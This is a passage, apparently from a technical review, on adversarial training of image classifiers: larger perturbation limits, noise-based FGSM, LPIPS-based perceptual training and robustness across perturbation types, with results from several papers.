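Addepalli and colleagues later used the better starting point to train their own networks at 16/255. With AWP, clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.3%, and accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rose from 15.9% to 22.6%. The improvement on both measures suggests that optimisation failed in the original run. With PGD training, clean accuracy rose from 64.9% to 72.0%, but accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 fell from 26.7% to 23.0%. The short second phase may have left that network closer to the one trained at 8/255.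 Clean accuracy in both cases remained below the roughly 80% reached by training at 8/255.

### Why the same ε gives different images

The set of allowed perturbations at a given ε is fixed, but the one the search finds depends on the model. The worst perturbation for an ordinary network looks like noise, while large perturbations for an adversarially trained network start to show features of another class.

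Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a simplified dataset. Feature 1 is +1 or −1 and matches the person's label 90% of the time. There are also many weak features, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the average over feature 1.

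An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average and make this classifier wrong on more than 99% of inputs. The person, who relies on feature 1, notices nothing important, because slight shifts in thousands of weak features amount to noise. A classifier that uses only feature 1 withstands the attack. An attacker can defeat it only by changing the sign of feature 1, which also changes what the person sees.

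As adversarial training makes a network more robust, the altered images it trains on can start to resemble other classes even if ε stays the same. Shaeiri and colleagues saw a similar progression on MNIST. They took two networks, one trained at ε = 0.3 and the other at ε = 0.4, and attacked both with perturbations of up to 0.45. Both attacks obscured the digit, but the attack on the network trained at 0.4 erased it more precisely.

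The effect of a perturbation on what people see may also depend on the photo's contrast. In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues inspected, changes of a given size altered the apparent class of low-contrast photos but left high-contrast ones recognisable. Many pictures in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, have low contrast, and the researchers set the limit for invisible changes there at 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. They judged the sample images themselves and offer the link with contrast as a hypothesis.

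### Training that allows for a changed label

If some images within 16/255 keep their label and others don't, training should treat them differently. Nobody can label them all, so Addepalli and colleagues designed two searches, each intended to produce one kind. They call the method Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), where the oracle is the person whose label counts as correct. Its base is AWP, and for CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

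1. For the first quarter of training, the limit is 4/255. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. Until the limit reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through, the program trains on ordinary adversarial images.
3. After that, it alternates between two kinds of update. For one, the search looks for an image that raises the loss but stays close to the original in LPIPS distance. The model learns to give this image the same answer as the original.
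4. For the other, the search uses PGD without the LPIPS penalty, so the image may resemble another class. The model learns to give an answer between its answers to the original and to a more strongly altered version.

The search in step 3 maximises

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and rises from 0 to 1. Too large a λ makes the attack harmless, because the search then stays close to the original. The researchers settled on 1 as about the smallest value that kept most images recognisable. The choice of the network whose activations LPIPS compares also matters. A standard AlexNet gave similar distances for noise-like and class-changing perturbations, while an adversarially trained network separated them. OA-AT uses a running average of the network in training.

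For step 4, write f(x) for the model's probabilities for the original, and f(x̂) for those it gives the more strongly altered version. The target is

$$w\,f(x)+(1-w)\,f(\hat{x})$$

with w falling from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the model gives the original a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and the strongly altered version 30% and 60%. At w = 0.8, the target is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". Ordinary TRADES would demand 90% and 5%. The adjustment is small, and it relies on the model's own opinion as a substitute for a person's. If the model wrongly sees a deer, the target moves in the wrong direction.

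Even so, the method improved on AWP trained at 8/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 80.2% against AWP's 80.5%. Accuracy under GAMA rose from 50.1% to 51.4% at 8/255 and from 19.7% to 22.7% at 16/255. The standard deviation across three repeated runs was less than 0.2 points, so these gains are unlikely to be chance. The researchers also tested both networks against Square combined with RayS, another attack that uses no gradient, because they judged that such attacks leave photos recognisable even at 16/255. Accuracy under this attack rose from 27.2% to 29.6%, and on a larger network from 30.9% to 35.3%.

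They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The results for ResNet-18, again in percent, are:

| Version trained up to 16/255 | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, no LPIPS penalty or mixed target | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |
| Rising limit only | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Rising limit and mixed target | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
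| Rising limit and LPIPS penalty | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

The full method recovers 8.6 points of clean accuracy, 5.5 from the rising limit and 3.1 from the two measures that allow for changed labels. The rising limit may make optimisation easier, but it also reduces the number of label-changing images the network trains on, since only the last quarter of training goes above 12/255. The split is therefore at best a rough guide to how much of the gain comes from easier optimisation and how much from better labels.

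The LPIPS penalty and the mixed target slightly lower accuracy at 16/255 under both GAMA and Square. GAMA can change an image's true class, and a model that still predicts the original class is scored as correct, so part of the drop under GAMA may be harmless. The drop under Square is harder to dismiss if its images keep their labels. The two measures do, however, clearly improve accuracy on unaltered images and at 8/255. Replacing LPIPS with a network trained to recognise label-changing perturbations gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't depend on LPIPS specifically.

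RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. In 2022, OA-AT reached 58.0% on that test with the larger network, compared with 56.2% for AWP, then the leading method without extra training images. In a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, on the page *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top two entries scored 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used still larger networks and 50 million additional synthetic images. The leaderboard doesn't list the perturbation limit used in training, so a high rank is not evidence for or against training on larger perturbations.

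### Adding noise and going past the limit

A training image can also end up outside the perturbation set because the program never moves it back inside. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found this useful in *Make Some Noise*, where they were trying to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. FGSM takes less computation than PGD because it needs only one gradient per image, but training with it can suddenly fail.

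With a perturbation limit of 6/255, an FGSM-trained network classified 56.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack. With a limit of 8/255, it classified none correctly, although its accuracy on unperturbed images was 86.4%. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the model abruptly becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks during training while remaining robust to the single-step attack it trains on. Earlier researchers had found a sharp peak in the loss close to the original image. A full FGSM step can jump over such a peak and land where the loss is low, so the model isn't trained on the smaller perturbations that fool it.

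The remedy in *Make Some Noise* is called N-FGSM. It first adds random noise η to the image, with each value drawn from the range −2ε to 2ε, and then takes one gradient step from the noisy image:

$$x_{\text{train}}=x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)$$

The program doesn't clip the result to within ε of the original. At ε = 8/255, a colour value can therefore change by up to 24 on the 0–255 scale. If a value starts at 100 and the noise adds 13, the gradient step can then raise it from 113 to 121.

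Clipping would bring that value back to 108. It would also have turned the noisy value of 113 into 108 without any gradient step, so the gradient would contribute nothing in this case. De Jorge and colleagues found that, across images, clipping reduced the gradient step's contribution and made the perturbations more like plain noise. At ε = 8/255, clipping significantly lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it further as they added more noise.

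Without clipping, N-FGSM reached 48.1% accuracy under the same PGD attack at 8/255, and training with ten-step PGD reached 51.3%. Their clean accuracies were nearly equal, at 80.6% and 80.7%, although the PGD training images stayed within 8/255 and the N-FGSM images often didn't. The average squared length of N-FGSM perturbations is 7/3 that of FGSM perturbations, which makes them about one and a half times as long. Exceeding the limit here lowered clean accuracy almost not at all, probably because most of the excess was random. Training on noise alone lowered clean accuracy much less than training on adversarial changes of comparable size, but it gave little protection against larger attacks.

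Larger perturbations don't prevent catastrophic overfitting by themselves. Lengthening the gradient step without adding noise left robust accuracy at zero. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε led to catastrophic overfitting again. Early in training, all the methods produced perturbations with interpretable shapes. After catastrophic overfitting, those from FGSM became hard to interpret, while those from N-FGSM and PGD kept their structure.

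De Jorge and colleagues also trained at larger limits than they used in the test. They kept the test at 8/255 and raised ε in N-FGSM, which enlarges both the noise and the gradient step:

| Training ε for N-FGSM | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| 12/255 | 71.5% | 50.2% |
| 16/255 | 63.2% | 46.5% |

Training at one and a half times the test limit raised robust accuracy by 2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9. Training at twice the limit did worse on both measures than training at the test limit. GradAlign, a method that needs more computation and keeps the loss close to linear around each image, followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the methods they compared did best when the training and test limits matched, taking clean accuracy into account.

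### Stopping the search early

Friendly adversarial training also allows a larger ε, but its perturbations are often much smaller than ε. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD soon after the model misclassifies the image. Suppose ε is 16/255, each step moves a colour value by a tenth of that, and the model misclassifies the image after three steps. If the search stops immediately, no value has moved by more than 4.8/255. If the model never misclassifies the image, the search uses all its steps. Most perturbations are small early in training, when the model is easy to fool, and they grow as the model becomes more robust.

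Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, in which PGD pushes altered images of one class deep into the region that the model associates with another. In a network's internal layers, they found that the activations for two CIFAR-10 classes overlapped heavily after a full 20-step search and much less after an early stop. People would probably still have recognised the objects, because the network had first been trained on unaltered photos, and perturbations against such a network tend to look like noise. Training can thus become harder because the model represents the classes similarly, even when the label copied from each original image is still correct.

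In their own tests, raising the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 45.3% to 49.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 89.3% to 87.0%. They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Addepalli and colleagues got a less favourable result when they repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 and stronger attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 75.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 48.1% to 47.3%. Differences in the network, training settings and attacks could all have contributed to the disagreement. Compared with ordinary PGD training at 16/255, stopping the search early still gave 10 points more clean accuracy, but 4 points less accuracy under GAMA at 16/255. The search stops when the model makes a mistake, without checking whether a person would now label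 the image differently. A weak model may make that mistake while the image still looks untouched, and a robust one may make it only after the object has begun to change.

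## Experiments that measure distance as people see it

Raising ε allows more pixel changes of every kind, including changes that make a frog look like a deer. Researchers can also widen the perturbation set by using a distance measure that counts a change as small if people find it minor, even if it alters many pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) built a training method on this idea in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aiming to train against every imperceptible change. Their experiments therefore also help show whether matching human vision more closely improves the training.

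### LPIPS

Their distance, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the picture. Two pictures are close in LPIPS if they produce similar activations across the classifier's layers.

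To compute the distance, a program scales the list at each position to length 1, takes the squared difference between the two pictures' lists, averages over positions and adds up the layers. Laidlaw and colleagues then take the square root:

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p}\lVert \hat g_{l,p}(x)-\hat g_{l,p}(x')\rVert_2^2}$$

Here ĝ is the scaled list at position p in layer l, and P is the number of positions in that layer. Suppose a network has one layer with four positions and two activations at each. If a perturbation changes the activations at only one position, from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the scaled lists there are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their squared difference is 0.08. Averaging over the four positions gives 0.02, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8).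 With the five AlexNet layers that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the distance can't exceed about 3.2.

The original LPIPS also gives each activation a weight fitted to human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements. In most of them, a person chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original patch of 64 × 64 pixels. Even without fitted weights, the AlexNet distance agreed with people's answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Euclidean distance. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the AlexNet distance closed about half of the gap between Euclidean distance and human agreement.

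These judgements are about appearance. The researchers didn't ask what the patches showed, and they kept the patches small partly so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than content. LPIPS therefore approximates how different two images look, and only indirectly indicates whether they should have the same label.

### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) keeps the training formula of Mądry and colleagues and changes only the perturbation set, which now contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The search is harder than with a pixel limit. PGD can return a colour value to its permitted range by clipping it, but there is no such simple rule for LPIPS, because a neural network computes the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty in what they call the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), which maximises

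$$M(x',y)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

M is the highest score the model gives any wrong class, minus its score for the correct class. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. At a limit of 0.5, the penalty for an image at distance 0.6 is 0.001 if λ is 0.01, but 10 if λ is 100. The program starts with λ at 0.01 and takes a series of gradient steps. If the image ends up outside the limit, the program multiplies λ by ten and continues, for five rounds in all. If the image is still outside, a final projection moves it back within the limit.

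Training needs a faster search, so PAT uses a version called Fast-LPA, which runs only once, raising λ from 1 to 10, and omits the final projection. When PAT also uses the classifier to measure distance, ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD.

Fast-LPA omits the projection, so its images may fall outside the allowed set. Laidlaw and colleagues call it unusable for evaluation but fine for training. An error on an image outside the set doesn't show that the model fails inside it, but training on such an image does no harm as long as the label copied from the original image is still correct.

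Fast-LPA can often exceed its limit. In a comparison of attacks in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), 41.6% of Fast-LPA's final images were outside the limit when it maximised a margin like M, and 73.8% were outside when it maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

PAT has two versions. One takes the activations from a fixed AlexNet. The other, called self-bounded, takes them from the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training.

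### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgements of adversarial images. They showed online participants a photo for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second image for one second. Participants then said whether the two images were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three limits each. The photos came from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photos in 100 classes.

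One attack used the usual limit on the change to each colour value, written L∞, and another used a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, written L2. StAdv slightly warps the image, ReColorAdv shifts its colours, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that store a compressed photo. The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different at the medium and large limits.

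| Attack | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (4/255, then 8/255) | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 42% | 75% |
| LPA (0.5, then 1) | 27% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the medium L∞ and L2 changes were nearly invisible under these conditions. At 8/255, the usual training limit for CIFAR-10, they noticed the change in well over a third of the pairs. Each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it, and perturbations made this way tend to be more structured and perhaps more visible.

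LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. A normally trained ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even a network with random weights did better than L2. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks. Attacks with a larger mean LPIPS distance are more noticeable on average, but LPIPS could still be badly wrong on individual images, and a search that maximises the model's loss may find those images.

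The participants judged only whether the images differed, so the study can't show how many of the visible changes would have altered the label, which is what matters for training.

### Accuracy under several attacks

The main comparison used ResNet-50 classifiers on two datasets. For ImageNet-100, union accuracy covers the five non-perceptual attacks at their medium limits. For CIFAR-10, it covers four attacks, without JPEG. The last column gives accuracy under LPA, with distance measured using AlexNet and limited to 0.5. All values are percentages.

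| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | StAdv | Union accuracy | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
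| CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Although PAT used none of the attacks in the union during training, its union accuracy on ImageNet-100 was more than double that of L2 training. Most of the improvement was against warping and recolouring attacks. On CIFAR-10, the improvement came with less robustness to ordinary pixel changes. Accuracy under the L∞ attack was about 30%, compared with 49.0% after L∞ training.

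PAT also left the models very weak against LPA, with even the best model keeping less than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 3% on ImageNet-100. The covering argument therefore can't explain the union scores, because it gives little assurance when a search of the larger perceptual set fools the model on nearly every image. The models must have learned something that carries over to the weaker attacks without making them robust throughout that set.

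Laidlaw and colleagues offer evidence that the perceptual set is broad. On ImageNet-100, LPA also fooled the model on nearly all the test photos that an L2 or StAdv attack could make it misclassify. But LPA may have used quite different perturbations to do so, so this overlap doesn't show that the perceptual set contains the other attacks' images.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) challenges the claim of broad protection with an attack that limits L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This attack reduced both an L2-trained model and a PAT model to 0% accuracy on ImageNet-100. LPA's perturbations were also spread across the image about as widely as those of an L2 attack. The paper concludes that the benefit of using perceptual distances in training is still unclear. That seems too sceptical about warping, where PAT had a large advantage over L2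 training, but the paper's results are a good reason not to treat PAT as protection against all imperceptible changes.

### Whether a closer match to human vision explains the gain

A more human-like distance did not consistently improve PAT's results, although it should have if PAT works because LPIPS resembles human vision. AlexNet's distance matched people's judgements best. On ImageNet-100 it led to a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 32.5% for the self-bounded version, but on CIFAR-10 it did better, with 27.8% compared with 21.9%.

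Laidlaw and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, which is that the test attacks exceeded the AlexNet version's training limit by less than they exceeded the self-bounded version's. The AlexNet version was trained with a limit of 1, and the average test attack was at distance 1.13 by AlexNet's measure, 13% beyond that limit. The self-bounded version was trained with a limit of 0.5, and the average attack was at 0.88 by the trained classifier's own measure, 76% beyond the limit. When they reduced the AlexNet version's limit to 0.7 to make the comparison fairer, its union accuracy fell to 16.7%, below that of the self-bounded version. Its clean accuracy was also slightly lower, at 80.0% against 82.4%.

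The self-bounded distance may not be a good measure of what people see. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a PAT-trained model with LPA under both distances, setting the AlexNet limit twice as high because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. The model's accuracy was at least 39.6% when its own activations defined the limit, and 2.4% when AlexNet's did. A model's answer depends on its activations, so limiting how far an attack can move them probably makes it much harder for the attack to change the answer. Training against such an attack may mostly teach the last layers to tolerate small shifts in the earlier ones.

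The size and variety of the perturbation set explain more of the results. On CIFAR-10, adding the missing projection to self-bounded training cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.9%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection similarly cut union accuracy to 4.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that leaving out the projection acts like raising the limit. So PAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on training images that exceeded the limit meant to keep them close to the originals.

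Training on larger changes of a single type also helped. Doubling the training limit for StAdv while leaving the test unchanged raised accuracy under StAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%. The same experiment with ReColorAdv raised accuracy from 65.0% to 81.2%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points in both cases. In experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, however, doubling the usual L∞ limit lowered accuracy at the original limit. One likely reason is that a stronger warp or colour shift usually leaves the object recognisable, while a freely chosen change to every pixel can add parts of another object.

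Larger perturbations aren't enough on their own, however. The model trained on stronger warping had a union accuracy of 0.2%, because it still had no defence against L∞ and L2 attacks. Training on all four CIFAR-10 attacks, using whichever gave the highest loss for each update, reached 21.4%, almost the same as self-bounded PAT. This method doesn't need a perceptual distance, but it requires knowing the attacks in advance and takes four times as long to train as PAT.

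A rough match with human vision can still help in choosing the set of perturbations. Attacks that people find similarly noticeable lie at very different pixel distances from the original photo, so an L∞ or L2 set large enough to include them all would also contain many damaging changes. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so one moderate LPIPS limit can cover several kinds of change. The experiments give no evidence that training keeps improving as the match gets closer, or that it works best just below the point where people notice a change. Participants saw a difference in 45% of pairs with LPA images made on ImageNet-100 at a limit of 1, the limit that gave the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10.

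### Perturbing the layers instead of the image

If the distance depends only on activations, training can perturb the activations directly. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, did this to make LPIPS training cheaper. For a single layer, write φ(x) for its activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into an answer. LPIPS training looks for an image x′ that raises the loss while φ(x′) stays within ε of φ(x). Kireev and colleagues drop the image and search for the change in activations:

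$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(h(\phi(x)+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

When several layers are selected, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) adds a perturbation to each, finds all the perturbations in one gradient step, and keeps each within its own Euclidean limit. Projecting a perturbation back within its limit is easy because it only requires shortening a vector. RLAT resembles the early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which training on perturbed layer outputs helped.

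The perturbed activations may not correspond to any possible image. If they don't, there is nothing to show a person, so it makes no sense to ask whether a person would notice the perturbation. Training still requires the copied label to make sense for those activations, but no human labeller could check this directly.

Kireev and colleagues wanted better accuracy on common corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog, noise and JPEG compression. These are visible changes that no attacker has optimised. Their tests use 15 kinds at five levels of severity and average the accuracy over all of them. With a ResNet-18, the results in percent were:

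| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Clean ImageNet-100 | Corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |

RLAT improves on ordinary training by a lot on CIFAR-10 and by a little on ImageNet-100. It beats L2 training by less than a percentage point on both, so the perceptual part of the method contributes little by itself. Adding RLAT to AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100.

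Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 0.8 hours, L2 training 1.3 hours, RLAT 1.8 hours, and PAT with Fast-LPA 9.4 hours. Models trained with RLAT were more robust to LPA than those from L2 training or PAT. However, Kireev and colleagues had tuned all the models for corruptions, which favours much smaller perturbation limits than Laidlaw and colleagues used.

The limits that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images were tiny. For L∞ training on CIFAR-10, a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on these images, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly less than ordinary training. For L2 training, the best limit was 0.1, or less than half a step out of 255 if spread evenly over all the colour values. The corruptions are about ten times as large in L2 distance. Training on imperceptible changes therefore improved accuracy on visible ones, even though the set of perturbations used in training didn't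 include them. The covering argument gives only a sufficient condition for protection, and random corruptions are far less demanding than a search for the model's worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues had also reported that PAT helps against corruptions, but they measured how much the error rises above its level on clean images. A model with poor clean accuracy can score well on this measure, and Kireev and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score. On ImageNet-100, the PAT model they tested lost 26 percentage points of accuracy between clean and corrupted images, compared with 39 for ordinary training. But it was less accurate on the corrupted images, at 45.2% against 47.5%, because its clean accuracy was only 71.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues had supplied this model, which used a larger network and was not tuned for corruptions, so a better-tuned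 PAT model might do better.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network, so small perturbations can distort its distances too. It can give a large distance to two nearly identical images, which keeps harmless changes out of the training set. It can also give a small distance to images that look quite different, which lets in changes that may have made the label wrong. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) points out that PAT relied on LPIPS before anyone had established whether it was robust to imperceptible changes.

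In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for pixel changes that maximise LPIPS. With a limit of 0.05 per colour value, or about 13/255, they raised the distance above 0.5 for nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation photos. They describe these changes as nearly imperceptible, but the changes may be more visible than that. Participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed 39% of L∞ changes at 8/255, although those perturbations had a different target.

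R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the LPIPS distance to make it more robust. The training perturbs one of the image patches that a person compared and teaches the distance to keep predicting that person's choice. On distortions made by neural networks, LPIPS agreed with people 83.5% of the time without an attack and 70.0% under an attack of 8/255 on one patch. R-LPIPS agreed with them 83.0% and 75.2% of the time. On traditional distortions such as blur and noise, R-LPIPS was also more robust, but it agreed with people less often on unattacked patches, at 70.9% compared with 74.6% for LPIPS.

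Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS to limit attacks on Laidlaw's CIFAR-10 models. With a limit of 0.5, the new version of LPA reduced the self-bounded model's accuracy from 2.1% to 0.0%, and the AlexNet model's from 9.8% to 0.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS does to the perturbations that had fooled LPIPS, so a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes than before. The researchers judged the changes in their sample images to be invisible but did not repeat the perceptibility study. They left training a classifier with R-LPIPS to future work.

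Later distances are built on stronger networks. DreamSim, for example, fine-tunes large image models on human similarity judgements and predicts those judgements better than LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that such distances are still extremely brittle under imperceptible attacks. It also finds that R-LPIPS and LipSim (a distance with mathematical guarantees against small changes) are more robust but perform considerably worse when not under attack. The paper introduces a distance based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. After adversarial training of CLIP's image network and further training on human judgements, this distance performs about as well as DreamSim and is also robust to attack.

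A better distance of this kind would be less likely to let a search exploit its errors. But it would not necessarily produce a better classifier, as AlexNet's lower score on ImageNet-100 shows. A fair test would use the new distance in PAT, compare it with LPIPS at limits that allow equally large changes, and check that people still give the altered images their original labels.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists LPIPS-based training among earlier defences. Its own method updates a model as new attacks appear instead of trying to cover every change in advance. It builds on adversarial training because the program can generate its training examples with each new attack. The method doesn't need a single distance that suits every kind of change, but the model can be vulnerable to a new attack until someone discovers it and trains against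 it.

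## Tests on changes the model was not trained against

Most adversarially trained networks learn from small changes spread over the whole image, but attackers and bad weather can produce other kinds. Calling such a network robust can therefore mean that it withstands the kind of change used in training, up to the same ε; changes that are small in another sense, such as large changes to a few pixels; or obvious changes that don't affect the correct label, such as stickers, fog or a noisy background. A good result on one kind doesn't establish robustness to the others.

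### Robustness at the trained ε

The evidence is strongest for changes of the same kind and size as those used in training. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a traffic-sign classifier on L∞ changes, raising the limit in stages to 16/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it classified 86.8% of signs correctly at 8/255 and 54.0% at 16/255, compared with 24.7% and 5.1% for an ordinary network. Their face-recognition network, trained the same way, reached 73.6% and 36.0%, while an ordinary one got every face wrong at both limits. These gains are large, though a stronger attack would probably lower the figures.

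Protection weakens when changes are larger than those used in training, even if they are of the same kind. A sign classifier trained only on changes of up to 4/255 correctly classified 91.9% of signs at that limit, 56.5% at 8/255 and 12.0% at 16/255.

### Other small changes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ changes of up to 4/255. It classified 71.0% of test images correctly under an L∞ attack of that size. They also attacked it with changes of up to 2000/255 in L1 distance, which lets an attacker change seven colour values from 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values by less than one step each. Only 16.4% of images were classified correctly under both attacks.

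Rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels did more damage. These changes are easy to see but leave the object recognisable. Against them alone, the network was right about 9% of the time, hardly better than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. It withstood both these changes and the L∞ attack on 8.7% of images. Training on the visible changes didn't protect against invisible ones either. A network trained on rotations and shifts withstood them on about 83% of images, but the L∞ attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

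#### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with the kind of simplified data that Addepalli and colleagues later used. Each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and 10,000 weak, noisy features that average 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones.

As before, an L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse the weak average but not the strong feature. An L1 attacker that can change the features by a total of at most 2 can flip the strong feature but barely change the sum of the weak features, which is typically around 300. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, while one that averages the weak features does the opposite.

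Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose the L∞ attacker takes a positive input and lowers every weak feature by 0.06. The strong feature is still usually +1, and the weak ones now average −0.03. If the L1 attacker takes a negative input and flips its strong feature, the result has exactly the same statistics. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. If R∞ and R₁ are the error rates under the two attacks, then

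$$\frac{R_\infty+R_1}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always answers +1 does just as well. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical bound for L∞ changes and rotations. A small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to a position that normally holds a weak one, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature can no longer locate it.

Training against more than one kind of change works better on photos. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever of the L∞ and L1 attacks gave the higher loss for each image, union accuracy was 61.1%, up from 16.4% for a network trained only on L∞ changes. Without any conflict between the two goals, it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the accuracies that two specialised networks achieved against their own attacks. Most of the L∞-trained network's failure therefore came from not training on L1 changes, and only about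 5 points came from the conflict. A network trained separately on L∞ changes and rotations was still more vulnerable to combinations of them. Its union accuracy was 65.7%, which fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each.

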